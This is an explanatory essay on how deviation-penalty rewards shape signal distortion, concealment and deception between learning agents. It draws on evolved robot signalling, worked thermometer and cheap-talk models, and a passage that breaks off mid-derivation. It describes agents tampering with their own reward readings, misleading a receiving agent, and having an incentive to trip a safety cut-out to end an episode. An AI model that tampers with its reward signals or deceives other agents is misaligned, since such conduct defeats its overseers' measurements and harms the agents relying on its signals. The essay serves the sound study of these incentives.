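# Deviation penalties and the manipulation of signals between learning agents

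## Deviation penalties, signals and what counts as manipulation

A deviation penalty is a reward that falls as some quantity moves away from a target. Engineers use such rewards to train controllers that hold a temperature, voltage or water level steady, and modellers of animal behaviour use them to represent hunger, thirst and body heat. When several learning agents share an environment, one of them can sometimes lower its penalty by changing what another agent observes about the quantity instead of changing the quantity itself. How far the penalty causes this behaviour is less clear than it seems, and the question only makes sense once a few concepts are defined.

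### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward, but training favors any behavior that earns it, including behavior the designer never thought of.

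An agent rarely sees the whole state of its environment. A poker player sees her own hand and the bets, and has to infer the rest. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives poker, StarCraft and the board game Diplomacy as standard examples of this partial observation. It matters for signaling because an agent that saw everything would not need other agents' signals, and nobody could mislead it.

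*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes the standard formal model for several agents, the partially observable stochastic game. All agents act at once, their joint action moves the environment to a new state, and each agent $i$ then receives its own reward $r^i$ and observation $o^i$. Each policy can use only that agent's own history of observations, actions and rewards. The observation at time $t$ depends on the state and on all the agents' preceding actions, so one agent's action can change what another sees. Every kind of distortion discussed below works through this dependence. If all agents receive the same reward, a special case that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes can capture only cooperation, a sender that misleads its partner into a worse action also lowers its own reward, but with separate rewards it need not.

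### The penalty, and a small agent that has to eat

In its simplest form the deviation penalty is

$$r = -(x - x^*)^2$$

where $x$ is the agent's state and $x^*$ the target state. The reward is zero at the target and negative everywhere else, being twice as far off costs four times as much, and overshooting costs the same as falling short.

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, describes a very small instance. A single agent has one internal variable, its energy, with a target of 0. Metabolism uses 0.05 at every step, and a meal adds 0.12. The agent can rest or try one of three arms. One arm holds food and yields a meal with probability 0.9, and the food has a 1% chance of moving at each step. If the energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, the agent "dies" and the episode restarts.

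Yoshida's reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from 0 between one step and the next, not the penalty itself. For an agent at −0.5, a meal brings it to −0.43 and earns about 6.5 points, while a step without food takes it to −0.55 and loses about 5.3. For an agent already at 0, a meal overshoots to 0.07 and loses 0.49, while skipping it loses only 0.25. Compared with skipping it, the same meal is therefore worth almost 12 points to the hungry agent and about −0.24 to the full one. These figures leave out a small amount that Yoshida subtracts for every action except resting.

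Rewarding improvement and penalising distance come to the same thing, given discounting. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, state the equivalence for paths that end at the target. Write $d_t$ for the deviation at step $t$. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

The starting deviation $d_0$ is fixed, so the policy that maximises the left side minimises the discounted sum of deviations on the right. The result needs discounting because with $\gamma = 1$ the last term vanishes and every path to the target scores the same, however long it takes. Yoshida's agent can therefore serve as an example of a deviation penalty, although the proof doesn't cover episodes that end in "death".

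Yoshida's environment contains only one agent, so that agent has no other agent to mislead. Researchers call this kind of agent homeostatic, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the idea to groups.

### Error, concealment, distortion, deception

A signal is anything one agent can observe and use to infer a state: a message, a sensor reading, a display, or another agent's movements. The sender is the agent that can affect the signal, and the receiver is the agent that reads it and acts on it. Distortion is the gap between what the signal indicates and the true value of the state the receiver infers from it, when some agent's policy produces that gap. For example, if the true value is 4 and a gauge shows 7 because the sender has learned to make it show 7, the distortion is 3. The same gap would count as error rather than distortion if a loose wire caused it.

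Two robot experiments illustrate the other distinctions. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put simulated robots, ten at a time, into an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second on the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second on the poison. Robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others to it risked losing its place. The researchers wrote no rule for when to use the light. They started with random controllers and bred from the best performers for 500 generations.

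When the robots in a group were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, they came to light up mostly away from the food. In 17 of 20 runs, other robots still drove towards blue light. Groups with lights did worse than control groups with disabled lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early on, robots flashed at random and crowded around the food, so blue light was a useful guide to it and the robots that followed it did well. Once following was established, in their account, robots that lit up elsewhere drew competitors away from the food.

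In a follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) measured how well the direction of the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell as robots evolved to keep their lights off near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up there. The value never reached zero, because as the light became a poorer guide, other robots followed it less. Lighting up near the food then did a robot less harm, which weakened selection for keeping the light off.

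The first paper calls this behaviour deceptive and the second calls it suppression, though the behaviour and conditions look much the same. Both terms are defensible. A robot that turns off its light at the food is concealing information, and a receiver who notices the darkness learns little. A robot that lights up in an empty corner is distorting information, since receivers take blue light to mean food. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* reports a similar division of deceptive path-planning tactics into hiding key information and presenting misleading information. In Mitri and colleagues' measurements, the light still pointed weakly towards food on average, which favours "concealment" for the population as a whole, though individual robots may have behaved differently.

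Deception requires more than distortion. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), sets three conditions: the signal must lead the receiver to a belief out of line with the sender's own, the receiver must act reasonably on that belief, and the action must benefit the sender, at least potentially. The survey presents this as a functional definition that doesn't depend on intention. It isn't fully functional in this sense, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, and it is hard to say what a very simple sender believes. The definition of distortion avoids this problem by comparing the signal with the actual state.

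### Distortion without intention

The robots are a good test of whether manipulation requires intention. Each controller had ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for the wheels and one for the light, and was specified by just 240 bits. It could not plausibly contain a model of what other robots think. Selection kept the wirings that scored well, and some of those made robots light up in misleading places. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, also concludes from the experiment that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity.

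Reinforcement learning can produce the same result by a different mechanism. Suppose an agent sometimes, by chance, sends a message that overstates its need, and a receiver responds by handing over food. Because the agent is rewarded, training raises the probability of that message in similar circumstances. After a few thousand repetitions, overstating its need is part of the agent's policy. The agent may also represent the receiver's beliefs and plan around them, but here too the result doesn't depend on it.

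Many writers want the definition to include intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds broad agreement that deception involves an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work through true statements. Its example is telling someone about recent plane crashes to keep them off a flight. Intention can also be defined formally in terms of behaviour alone, as in the causal definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023).

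Carroll and colleagues sort notions of manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They have humans in mind as the targets, but most of their account also applies to artificial receivers. Harm is easier to measure in that case, because a researcher can measure it as the reward the receiver loses. They also warn that a system may have an incentive for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour would raise its reward in training, and still never learn it for lack of data, training or capacity. This warning applies fully to artificial receivers, so showing that distortion would raise an agent's reward does not show that the agent distorts its signals.

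They also object to dropping intention, because an agent exploring at random will sometimes do something misleading and profitable, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. Chen and colleagues propose three observable signs that distinguish a learned strategy from a lucky error: the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what the receiver does. This suggests that a sender manipulates a receiver when its policy reliably distorts or withholds a signal because the receiver's response raises the sender's reward. One can test this causal claim by checking whether further training stops favouring the behaviour once the receiver stops responding.

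### Two routes to a lower penalty

A sender under a deviation penalty can profit from distortion in two quite different ways.

In the *reading route*, the designer computes the penalty from a reading, so the agent can lower the penalty directly by changing the reading. For example, a designer might penalise a pump controller by the squared difference between a tank's target depth of two metres and the depth shown on a float gauge. If the controller jams the float at two metres, the penalty falls to zero even as the tank runs dry.

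In the *receiver route*, the penalty depends on the true state, and distorting the signal helps the sender only because a receiver reacts to it. For example, a robot's penalty depends on its actual battery charge, and a second robot gives up the charging dock if the first reports the lower charge. If the first robot reports 10% when its charge is 40%, the false report doesn't itself change the charge, but it gets the robot the dock.

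A little notation shows how differently the two behave. Let the sender add a distortion $m$ to the true state, so that the signal is $y = x + m$. On the reading route the reward is $-(x + m - x^*)^2$. It is highest at $m = x^* - x$, whatever anybody else does. On the receiver route the reward is $-(x' - x^*)^2$, where $x'$ is the state after the receiver has taken its action $a(y)$, and the effect of a little more distortion is

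$$\frac{dr}{dm} = -2\,(x' - x^*)\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{dy}$$

A sender gains from a small distortion only if the sender is off target, the receiver's action changes the sender's state, and the receiver responds to the signal.

Other researchers have studied the reading route under a different name. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call it tampering with the input to the reward function. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. They also point out that an agent loses information if it corrupts a reading that it steers by, so it has some reason to leave that reading alone even when its reward depends on it. The agent no longer has this reason if the reward function has its own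 sensor.

The agent in Yoshida's energy model cannot tamper with its energy reading, because the simulation has it sense its actual energy level directly. A physical robot with a battery gauge would not have that protection. If a second agent relies on the same gauge, tampering misleads that agent too, even though its reaction played no part in why the first agent learned to tamper. Under the standard above, this distorts the signal without manipulating the second agent, but the second agent is no better off than if it had been manipulated.

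The routes can be distinguished with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from an agent's decision through the variables it affects to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can influence its reward *via* that variable. In the paper's running example, a recommender can raise clicks by changing the user's opinions. The reading route runs from decision to reading to reward. The receiver route runs from decision to signal to the receiver's action to the state to reward. An experimenter can therefore hide the signal from the receiver and continue training. A habit that depends on the receiver route should then fade, while tampering with the reading should continue.

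A missing path in the diagrams rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that there may be one. The 2021 analysis also covers a single decision-maker, so it fits a sender facing a receiver whose policy stays fixed. When the receiver also learns, the value of a given distortion to the sender changes, as it did for the robots whose neighbours followed the blue light less and less.

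### Is it the penalty, or any reward at all?

Does a deviation penalty itself encourage distortion, or does any reward do so once a receiver's response is worth changing?

The robots are evidence for the second answer. They gained points for food and lost points for poison, with no target state in the score, and misleading signals still evolved. Floreano and colleagues used that same score in four treatments, and deceptive signalling evolved only when the robots were unrelated and selected on individual performance. When groups consisted of identical robots and selection worked on whole groups, the lights became useful, marking the food in 12 of 20 runs and the poison in the other eight. The treatments differed in who shared the benefit of an honest signal. This evidence is limited because the experiment used artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning, and using the light carried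 no penalty. But *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* supports the same answer with agents that plan and model each other. Their reward did not include information, and senders still learned to make their actions less informative or actively misleading.

The reading route also arises without deviation penalties. In a gridworld example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the reward is the number of diamonds in view, and the agent can get the maximum reward by covering its camera with pictures of diamonds.

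A deviation penalty might still change when and how much an agent distorts. The formula for the receiver route contains the factor $x' - x^*$, which is zero at the target and grows with distance, so we would expect a sender to be honest near its target and to exaggerate when far from it. Exaggeration should also have a limit, since a receiver that responds too generously pushes the sender past its target, where it is penalized again. A sender rewarded a fixed amount per unit of food has neither reason to hold back. These are inferences from the shape of the function. Nobody appears to have tested them by training the same agents in the same environment, once with a deviation penalty and once with a reward of another shape, and comparing the distortion.

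## Two agents and one thermometer, a worked example

A small invented model shows how the receiver route works in numbers. All its results come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

Agents A and B share a room with one thermometer. B runs the heater and adjusts it until the thermometer reads 20 degrees, which is B's target. A's target is 22. A has no access to the heater, but it can lower the reading by $d$ degrees, for instance by cooling the sensor. Doing so has a distortion cost of $c\,d^2$, where $c$ is a positive number. B responds by heating until the reading is back at 20, and by then the true temperature is $20 + d$. That leaves A $2-d$ degrees short of its target, with a total loss of

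$$(2-d)^2 + c\,d^2$$

Increasing the distortion $d$ lowers the first term at the rate $2(2-d)$ and raises the second at the rate $2cd$. The loss is smallest where the two rates are equal, at $d = 2/(1+c)$.

With $c = 1$, A lowers the reading by one degree. A's loss falls from 4 to 2, and B reads 20 when the room is at 21. If B's penalty is the squared distance of the true temperature from 20, B loses 1. The combined loss still falls, from 4 to 3, because the room ends up halfway between the two targets. So a distortion can harm the receiver while lowering the total loss. If B's designer computes the penalty from the reading instead, B's recorded loss is zero, so training gives B no reason to change.

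Raising $c$ shrinks the distortion but never removes it, because a squared penalty is almost zero when $d$ is very small. If the penalty is instead a constant $k$ per degree, the best distortion is $2 - k/2$, which reaches zero at $k = 4$.

### The shape of A's reward

Suppose A also receives 10 points a round regardless of what happens. Its reward is now 6 if it leaves the thermometer alone and 8 if it distorts it by one degree. These rewards no longer look like a penalty, but the best distortion is still one degree, because adding a constant to every option doesn't change which is best.

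Other changes do affect how much A distorts the reading. If A's penalty is the plain distance from 22, each degree of warmth reduces it by 1 however cold the room is, and A stops where $2cd = 1$, which is half a degree when $c = 1$. If the penalty is zero anywhere within 2 degrees of the target, A has no penalty at 20 and leaves the thermometer alone. The table gives the best distortion for five rewards and three targets, with $c = 1$ throughout.

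| A's reward | Target 20.4 | Target 22 | Target 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared distance | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus a constant bonus | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Minus absolute distance | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero within 2 degrees, minus squared excess beyond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One point per degree of warmth, no target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row has no deviation penalty, but for the two higher targets it produces the same distortion as the absolute-distance penalty. A responds to how much it gains from moving the temperature a little further, whether the reward is positive or negative.

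The table also shows that under the squared penalty, a sender is nearly honest close to its target and exaggerates far from it, as the receiver-route formula suggests. Under absolute distance, however, A distorts just as much at a gap of 4 degrees as at a gap of 2, and at a gap of 0.4 it distorts twice as much as it would under the squared penalty.

Distortion can also benefit an agent when its marginal gain is zero. Suppose A is fined 5 points whenever the room is more than 2 degrees from its target of 23, and the room is at 20. Warming the room slightly gains A nothing, because the fine still applies. A full degree of distortion loses A 1 point but avoids the 5-point fine, so the best policy distorts by exactly one degree. A learner that only tries very small changes might never find this policy.

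An agent's incentive to distort the thermometer can also depend on its other needs. Yoshida and colleagues define an agent's drive, its overall deviation, by raising each need's deviation to a power, adding the results and taking a root. With both exponents at 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. They describe how deprivation in one need can then suppress the value of relieving another. When A's room is 2 degrees too cold, also having an energy level 5 units off target lowers its best distortion of the thermometer from 0.5 to about 0.17 under straight-line distance. The effect disappears if the designer adds up squared deviations without taking a root, because each need then contributes separately.

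### When B allows for the distortion

So far B has taken the reading at face value. Suppose instead that B has worked out roughly how far off the reading tends to be, say from a second thermometer that it can consult now and then, and adds $e$ degrees back. B now heats until the reading is $20 - e$, so the true temperature is $20 + d - e$ and A's loss becomes

$$(2 + e - d)^2 + c\,d^2$$

with its minimum at $d = (2+e)/(1+c)$. B's correction makes the room colder, which puts A further from its target and gives it more to gain from distorting.

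Suppose $c = 1$. A first distorts the reading by 1 degree. B corrects by 1, and A's best response rises to 1.5. B then corrects by 1.5, and A's best response rises to 1.75. The remaining distance to 2 halves each time, and the process converges to $d = e = 2/c$, where B adds back the amount A distorts.

At that point the room is at 20, where it would have been if A had never touched the thermometer. A loses 4 for being two degrees short and another 4 to the distortion penalty. The total of 8 is twice what it would lose if distortion were impossible. In general A loses $4 + 4/c$, so a smaller penalty leaves it worse off, the reverse of the case in which B was naive. A can't do better by stopping on its own, because if B still adds 2, the room falls to 18 and A loses 16.

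Economists call this signal jamming. The term comes from *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), which models an established firm facing a new competitor. The newcomer doesn't know how profitable it will be, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. The established firm preys on the newcomer to interfere with that inference. In older reputation models, a predator signals something about itself to rivals, but here everyone already knows what the predator is like. The underlying idea goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on career concerns, in which employers judge a manager's ability from results, the manager works harder to look able, and the employers allow for the extra effort.

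The exact cancellation depends on B knowing A's target and costs. Suppose $c$ is still 1, but B knows only that A's target is equally likely to be 20 or 24. B's best correction is then 2 degrees. An A with target 24 distorts by 3, leaving the room at 21. An A with target 20 distorts by 1, leaving the room at 19. This second A distorts even though it has the same target as B, because an honest reading would leave the room at 18. Both agents would be better off if B trusted this A's reading, but B cannot tell which target A has.

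Similar complications arise in market entry. In Rasmusen (1997), a potential rival observes an incumbent's profits, which the incumbent can manipulate. The size of the monopoly premium and the prior probability that the market is large determine whether the profits reveal the market's size, and whether the possibility of manipulation encourages or discourages entry. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* reports an experiment in which an incumbent could choose a predatory price when demand was high, to make the market look unprofitable. Jamming became more common as the discount factor rose, as the theory predicts. But entrants also wrongly stayed out when the incumbent wasn't jamming, which resembles B adding 2 degrees to an honest reading.

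The shape of the penalty matters more once B corrects. Under an absolute-distance penalty, pushing A further from its target doesn't raise the value of the next degree, so A keeps its distortion at 0.5 and loses 2.25 in equilibrium, compared with 2 if there were no distortion. The squared penalty causes the escalation to 8. With the 2-degree tolerance band, A has no reason to distort and B has nothing to correct, so both stay at zero.

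### Rewarding improvement instead of penalising distance

Many homeostatic agents receive a reward for reducing their deviation. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) builds its theory on this definition of reward, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* uses it too. Does this definition change the incentive to distort?

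Suppose A and a naive B repeat the thermometer situation at every step, forever, and let $D_t$ be A's squared distance from its target at the start of step $t$. As with Yoshida's energy agent, the discounted sum of improvements equals the starting deviation $D_0$ minus $1-\gamma$ times an ordinary penalty on each step's deviation. A cannot change $D_0$, so the reward for improvement, on its own, ranks A's policies exactly as the penalty does.

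A distortion cost upsets this, because it doesn't shrink with the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the penalty counts for a hundredth of what it did, because warmth gained at one step counts as an improvement once, and if A stops distorting, the lost warmth counts against it a step later. The distortion cost stays the same, so the best distortion falls from 1 degree to about 0.02. To restore the original behaviour, the designer has to multiply the distortion cost by 0.01 as well. Anyone comparing the two rewards without that adjustment would wrongly conclude that rewarding improvement makes agents honest, when it only made the distortion cost a hundred times larger relative to the penalty.

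Episodes that end break the equivalence in a different place. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, writes out the sum for an episode of length $T$:

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right) - \gamma^{T-1}D_T$$

The last deviation lacks the factor $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts about a hundred times as much as the one before it. If A's distortion cost is unadjusted and A can tell when the episode is about to end, its best policy is to distort by 0.02 degrees at every step except the last, when it should distort by a full degree.

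The plain squared penalty causes more trouble if A can end the episode itself. In a room at 20 degrees, A loses 4 points a step, which comes to 400 over an endless discounted future, but it loses only 4 if it ends the episode after one step. This gives A a strong reason to stop the episode by any means, including a distortion that trips a safety cut-out. The reward for improvement gives it no such reason, since A receives zero in a room that stays at 20 whether or not the episode ends. The constant bonus, harmless until now, also starts to matter, because five points a step would turn each loss of 4 into a gain of 1, and A would do better to keep the episode going.

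### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

The reward for improvement equals the penalty, scaled by $1-\gamma$, plus an extra term $D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}$. Over an endless episode the discounted extra terms add up to $D_0$ whatever A does, which is one case of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Their safe form assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state $s$ and pays the agent

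$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an endless episode the extra payments add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the best policy stays the best. In the thermometer model $\Phi$ is simply $-D$. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about how the environment works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

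Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, illustrates the danger with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move in the right direction also earns 3 points, riding in circles scores more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who saw something similar when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the cyclist loses the points it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. This cancellation again needs care when episodes end, and for the undiscounted case Klassen requires the final state to have potential zero.

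Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that with several learning agents, potential-based shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. This is true however many of the agents receive shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved a similar result for general-sum games, in which one agent's gain need not be another's loss. In the thermometer model, potential-based shaping of A's reward therefore leaves the equilibrium distortion at $2/c$, even if the designer computes the potential from the thermometer reading. A penalty on the reading would give A a new reason to tamper with it, but potential-based shaping cancels at later steps whatever reward A gained from the tampering.

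Potential-based reward shaping can change which equilibrium agents learn without changing the equilibria themselves. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. One agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a gamble, in which the pair earn 10 if they then pick matching actions and lose 10 if they don't. They ran each condition 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents ended up coordinating on the 10 points 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so 100% of the time. With one that favoured mismatched actions, they did so 0% of the time and instead took the safe option, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. The agents converged on mismatching and its loss of 10 only when Devlin and Kudenko added rewards that were not potential-based.

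The thermometer model has a single equilibrium, so shaping could only change how A and B reach it. Models in which agents send each other messages often have several equilibria, some informative and some not, and a shaping term could move learners from one to another without changing anyone's incentives.

### From the best policy to a trained one

These calculations all concern the best policy, which a trained agent may not find. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies on an agent that had to learn continuous motor control. Rewarding the difference in drive worked best. So the form of the reward can matter to a learner even where theory treats two forms as equivalent, though this experiment had no second agent for the learner to mislead.

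Metoyer's experiments show a much larger gap between the best policy and the learned one. The agent earned reward for solving small grid-world puzzles, such as fetching a key and unlocking a door to reach a goal. It also earned reward for relieving three growing needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Metoyer then gave it an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using that action is the reading route, because the agent tampers with its own need signal.

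Tampering could not gain an agent much, because the needs start with a combined drive of 0.75 and Metoyer's formula caps the total relief in any episode at that amount. On all 200 sampled layouts of each puzzle, Metoyer found a solution worth more than the cap, and the best solutions used the reset only once or twice. The trained agents did far worse, solving the key-and-door puzzle in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, against 71 of 80 without it. Their choice of actions stayed close to random, so they hadn't settled on an exploit either.

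Penalizing use of the reset helped, but not at the level theory suggested. In a simplified version of the puzzle, the best policy stops using the reset at a penalty of about 0.011 per press when needs grow slowly. At 0.01, trained agents solved the full puzzle in only 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 when no reset was available. At 0.1, they solved it every time. Metoyer registered predictions before training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the results easier to trust, but the comparison with the best possible solutions came after the experiments. Likewise, $2/(1+c)$ may poorly predict what a trained A would do in the thermometer model, even if the arithmetic is right.

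Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which only the shape of A's reward changes. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) says earlier work on deception between learning agents mainly studied how reward changes affect it, but changing who gains from deception, or by how much, differs from changing the shape of a penalty.

The model makes definite predictions for such a test. With $c = 1$, A's target at 22 and a B that never corrects, the squared penalty should produce 1 degree of distortion, the absolute-distance penalty 0.5 and the tolerance band none. If B learns to correct, the figures become 2, 0.5 and zero. The experimenter would also have to vary A's target, because at a single target a change in the penalty's size can have the same effect as a change in its shape. With a target of 22 and a B that never corrects, doubling the absolute-distance penalty produces 1 degree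 of distortion, the same as the squared penalty. At a target of 24, the squared penalty produces 2 degrees and the doubled absolute-distance penalty still produces 1.

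## A sender and a receiver with quadratic losses

In the thermometer model, A was penalized for distortion, and the penalty determined how far A went and where the escalation between A and B stopped. The standard economic model of biased advice has no penalty for distortion. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows something that a receiver needs and can say anything about it. In the version most later work uses, both parties have squared deviation penalties, so the model isolates the effect of conflicting targets.

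The state $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action $a$. Their rewards are

$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

The receiver wants the action to match the state $\omega$, while the sender wants it to be higher than $\omega$ by $b$, the bias. For example, $\omega$ might be the stock a shop will need next week. The supplier's forecasting program has this figure but the shop's ordering program doesn't, and the supplier would like the shop to order slightly more than it needs.

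### A receiver who believes every report

Suppose the receiver sets $a$ to the number it hears. The sender then reports $\omega + b$, so the action matches the sender's target and the sender loses nothing. The receiver is off by $b$ and loses $b^2$, which is 0.01 when $b = 0.1$. With that value of $b$, the sender misses its target only in states above 0.9, where it would need to report more than 1 and can't.

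A receiver who noticed the habit would subtract 0.1 from each report. The sender would then add 0.2, the receiver would subtract 0.2, and so on. In the thermometer model this escalation stopped at $2/c$ because the penalty grew with the distortion. Here no penalty stops it, so the reports climb until they bunch at 1 and the receiver learns very little from them. A private code doesn't help, because if it let the receiver work out the state exactly, a sender in state 0.5 would send the message for 0.6.

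### Messages that name an interval

Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the sender divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

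Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the derivation for squared penalties. Call the boundaries $t_0 = 0, t_1, \dots, t_N = 1$. A receiver who knows only the interval loses least, on average, by choosing its midpoint. A sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary $t_j$ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. Its target $t_j + b$ therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

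$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1}-t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths add up to $N\ell + 2N(N-1)b$, which has to equal 1. Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

With $b = 0.1$, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. The lower interval has length 0.3. The sender in effect says "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it, and the receiver answers with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 has a target of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either action.

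Smaller biases allow finer messages, with up to seven intervals at $b = 0.01$. Two intervals require $4b < 1$, so the sender communicates nothing when $b$ is 0.25 or more. Communicating nothing, which economists call babbling, is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, because the sender has no reason to be informative if the receiver ignores the messages.

The table gives average losses at $b = 0.1$, by arithmetic from the model.

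| | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver believes inflated reports | 0.009 | 0.0003 |
| Receiver learns the exact state | 0 | 0.010 |
| Two intervals | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.093 |

This receiver loses less than a third as much when it is fooled as it does in the best equilibrium. A receiver that believes the sender is off by 0.1, while one that hears only "high" may be off by as much as 0.35. The sender also loses four times as much in that equilibrium as it would if the receiver knew the state. It would therefore like to promise honesty, but it would break the promise once it had seen the state, and the receiver knows that.

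The two-interval equilibrium does not systematically mislead the receiver. The receiver correctly interprets "high" as "above 0.3", so its guess is right on average. By the definitions used so far, this is closer to concealment than to distortion, and the harm comes from the information the sender can no longer credibly convey.

### What the targets do and what the penalty does

If $b = 0$ and everything else stays the same, including the squared penalties, both parties want $a = \omega$, full honesty is an equilibrium, and neither party loses anything. So in this model the loss of information comes from the gap between the targets, not from the penalty alone.

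The curvature of the penalty has little effect on the intervals. The derivation used two facts: the receiver picks the midpoint, and a boundary sender is indifferent when its target is equally far from two actions. Both also hold when the penalty is the absolute distance or its fourth power, so those penalties produce the same intervals. The shape mattered in the thermometer model because A weighed additional warmth against the additional loss from distortion. A sender that loses nothing by sending a message only compares which available action is closer to its target.

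A tolerance band does change the result. If the sender's penalty is zero within 0.1 of its target and $b = 0.1$, the sender incurs no penalty when it reports honestly, so full honesty is an equilibrium again.

Removing the target makes communication worse. Suppose the sender gets one point per unit of action, whatever the state. It then always prefers the message that produces the highest action, so the receiver can't learn anything useful from any message. Under the squared penalty, a sender in state 0.1 has a target of 0.2 and prefers the action 0.15 to 0.65, because 0.65 is much further from the target. The penalty for overshooting makes the message "low" believable. At a bias of 0.1, a deviation penalty therefore supports more honesty than a reward for pushing the action up. These comparisons follow from the arithmetic and don't show what a trained agent would do.

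### When lying has a cost

Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added a penalty for distortion back into the model. It might come from the effort of falsifying data, fines after an audit, or a dislike of lying. In the worked example, the sender loses $k(\rho - \omega)^2$ for reporting $\rho$ in state $\omega$, so reports now have a literal meaning.

Suppose the receiver can decode a range of reports exactly. By reporting slightly more, the sender makes the receiver infer a slightly higher state, which is worth $2b$ per unit of action. It also pays slightly more for the lie. The gain and the cost balance when

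$$\rho'(\omega) = \frac{b}{k\,(\rho(\omega)-\omega)}$$

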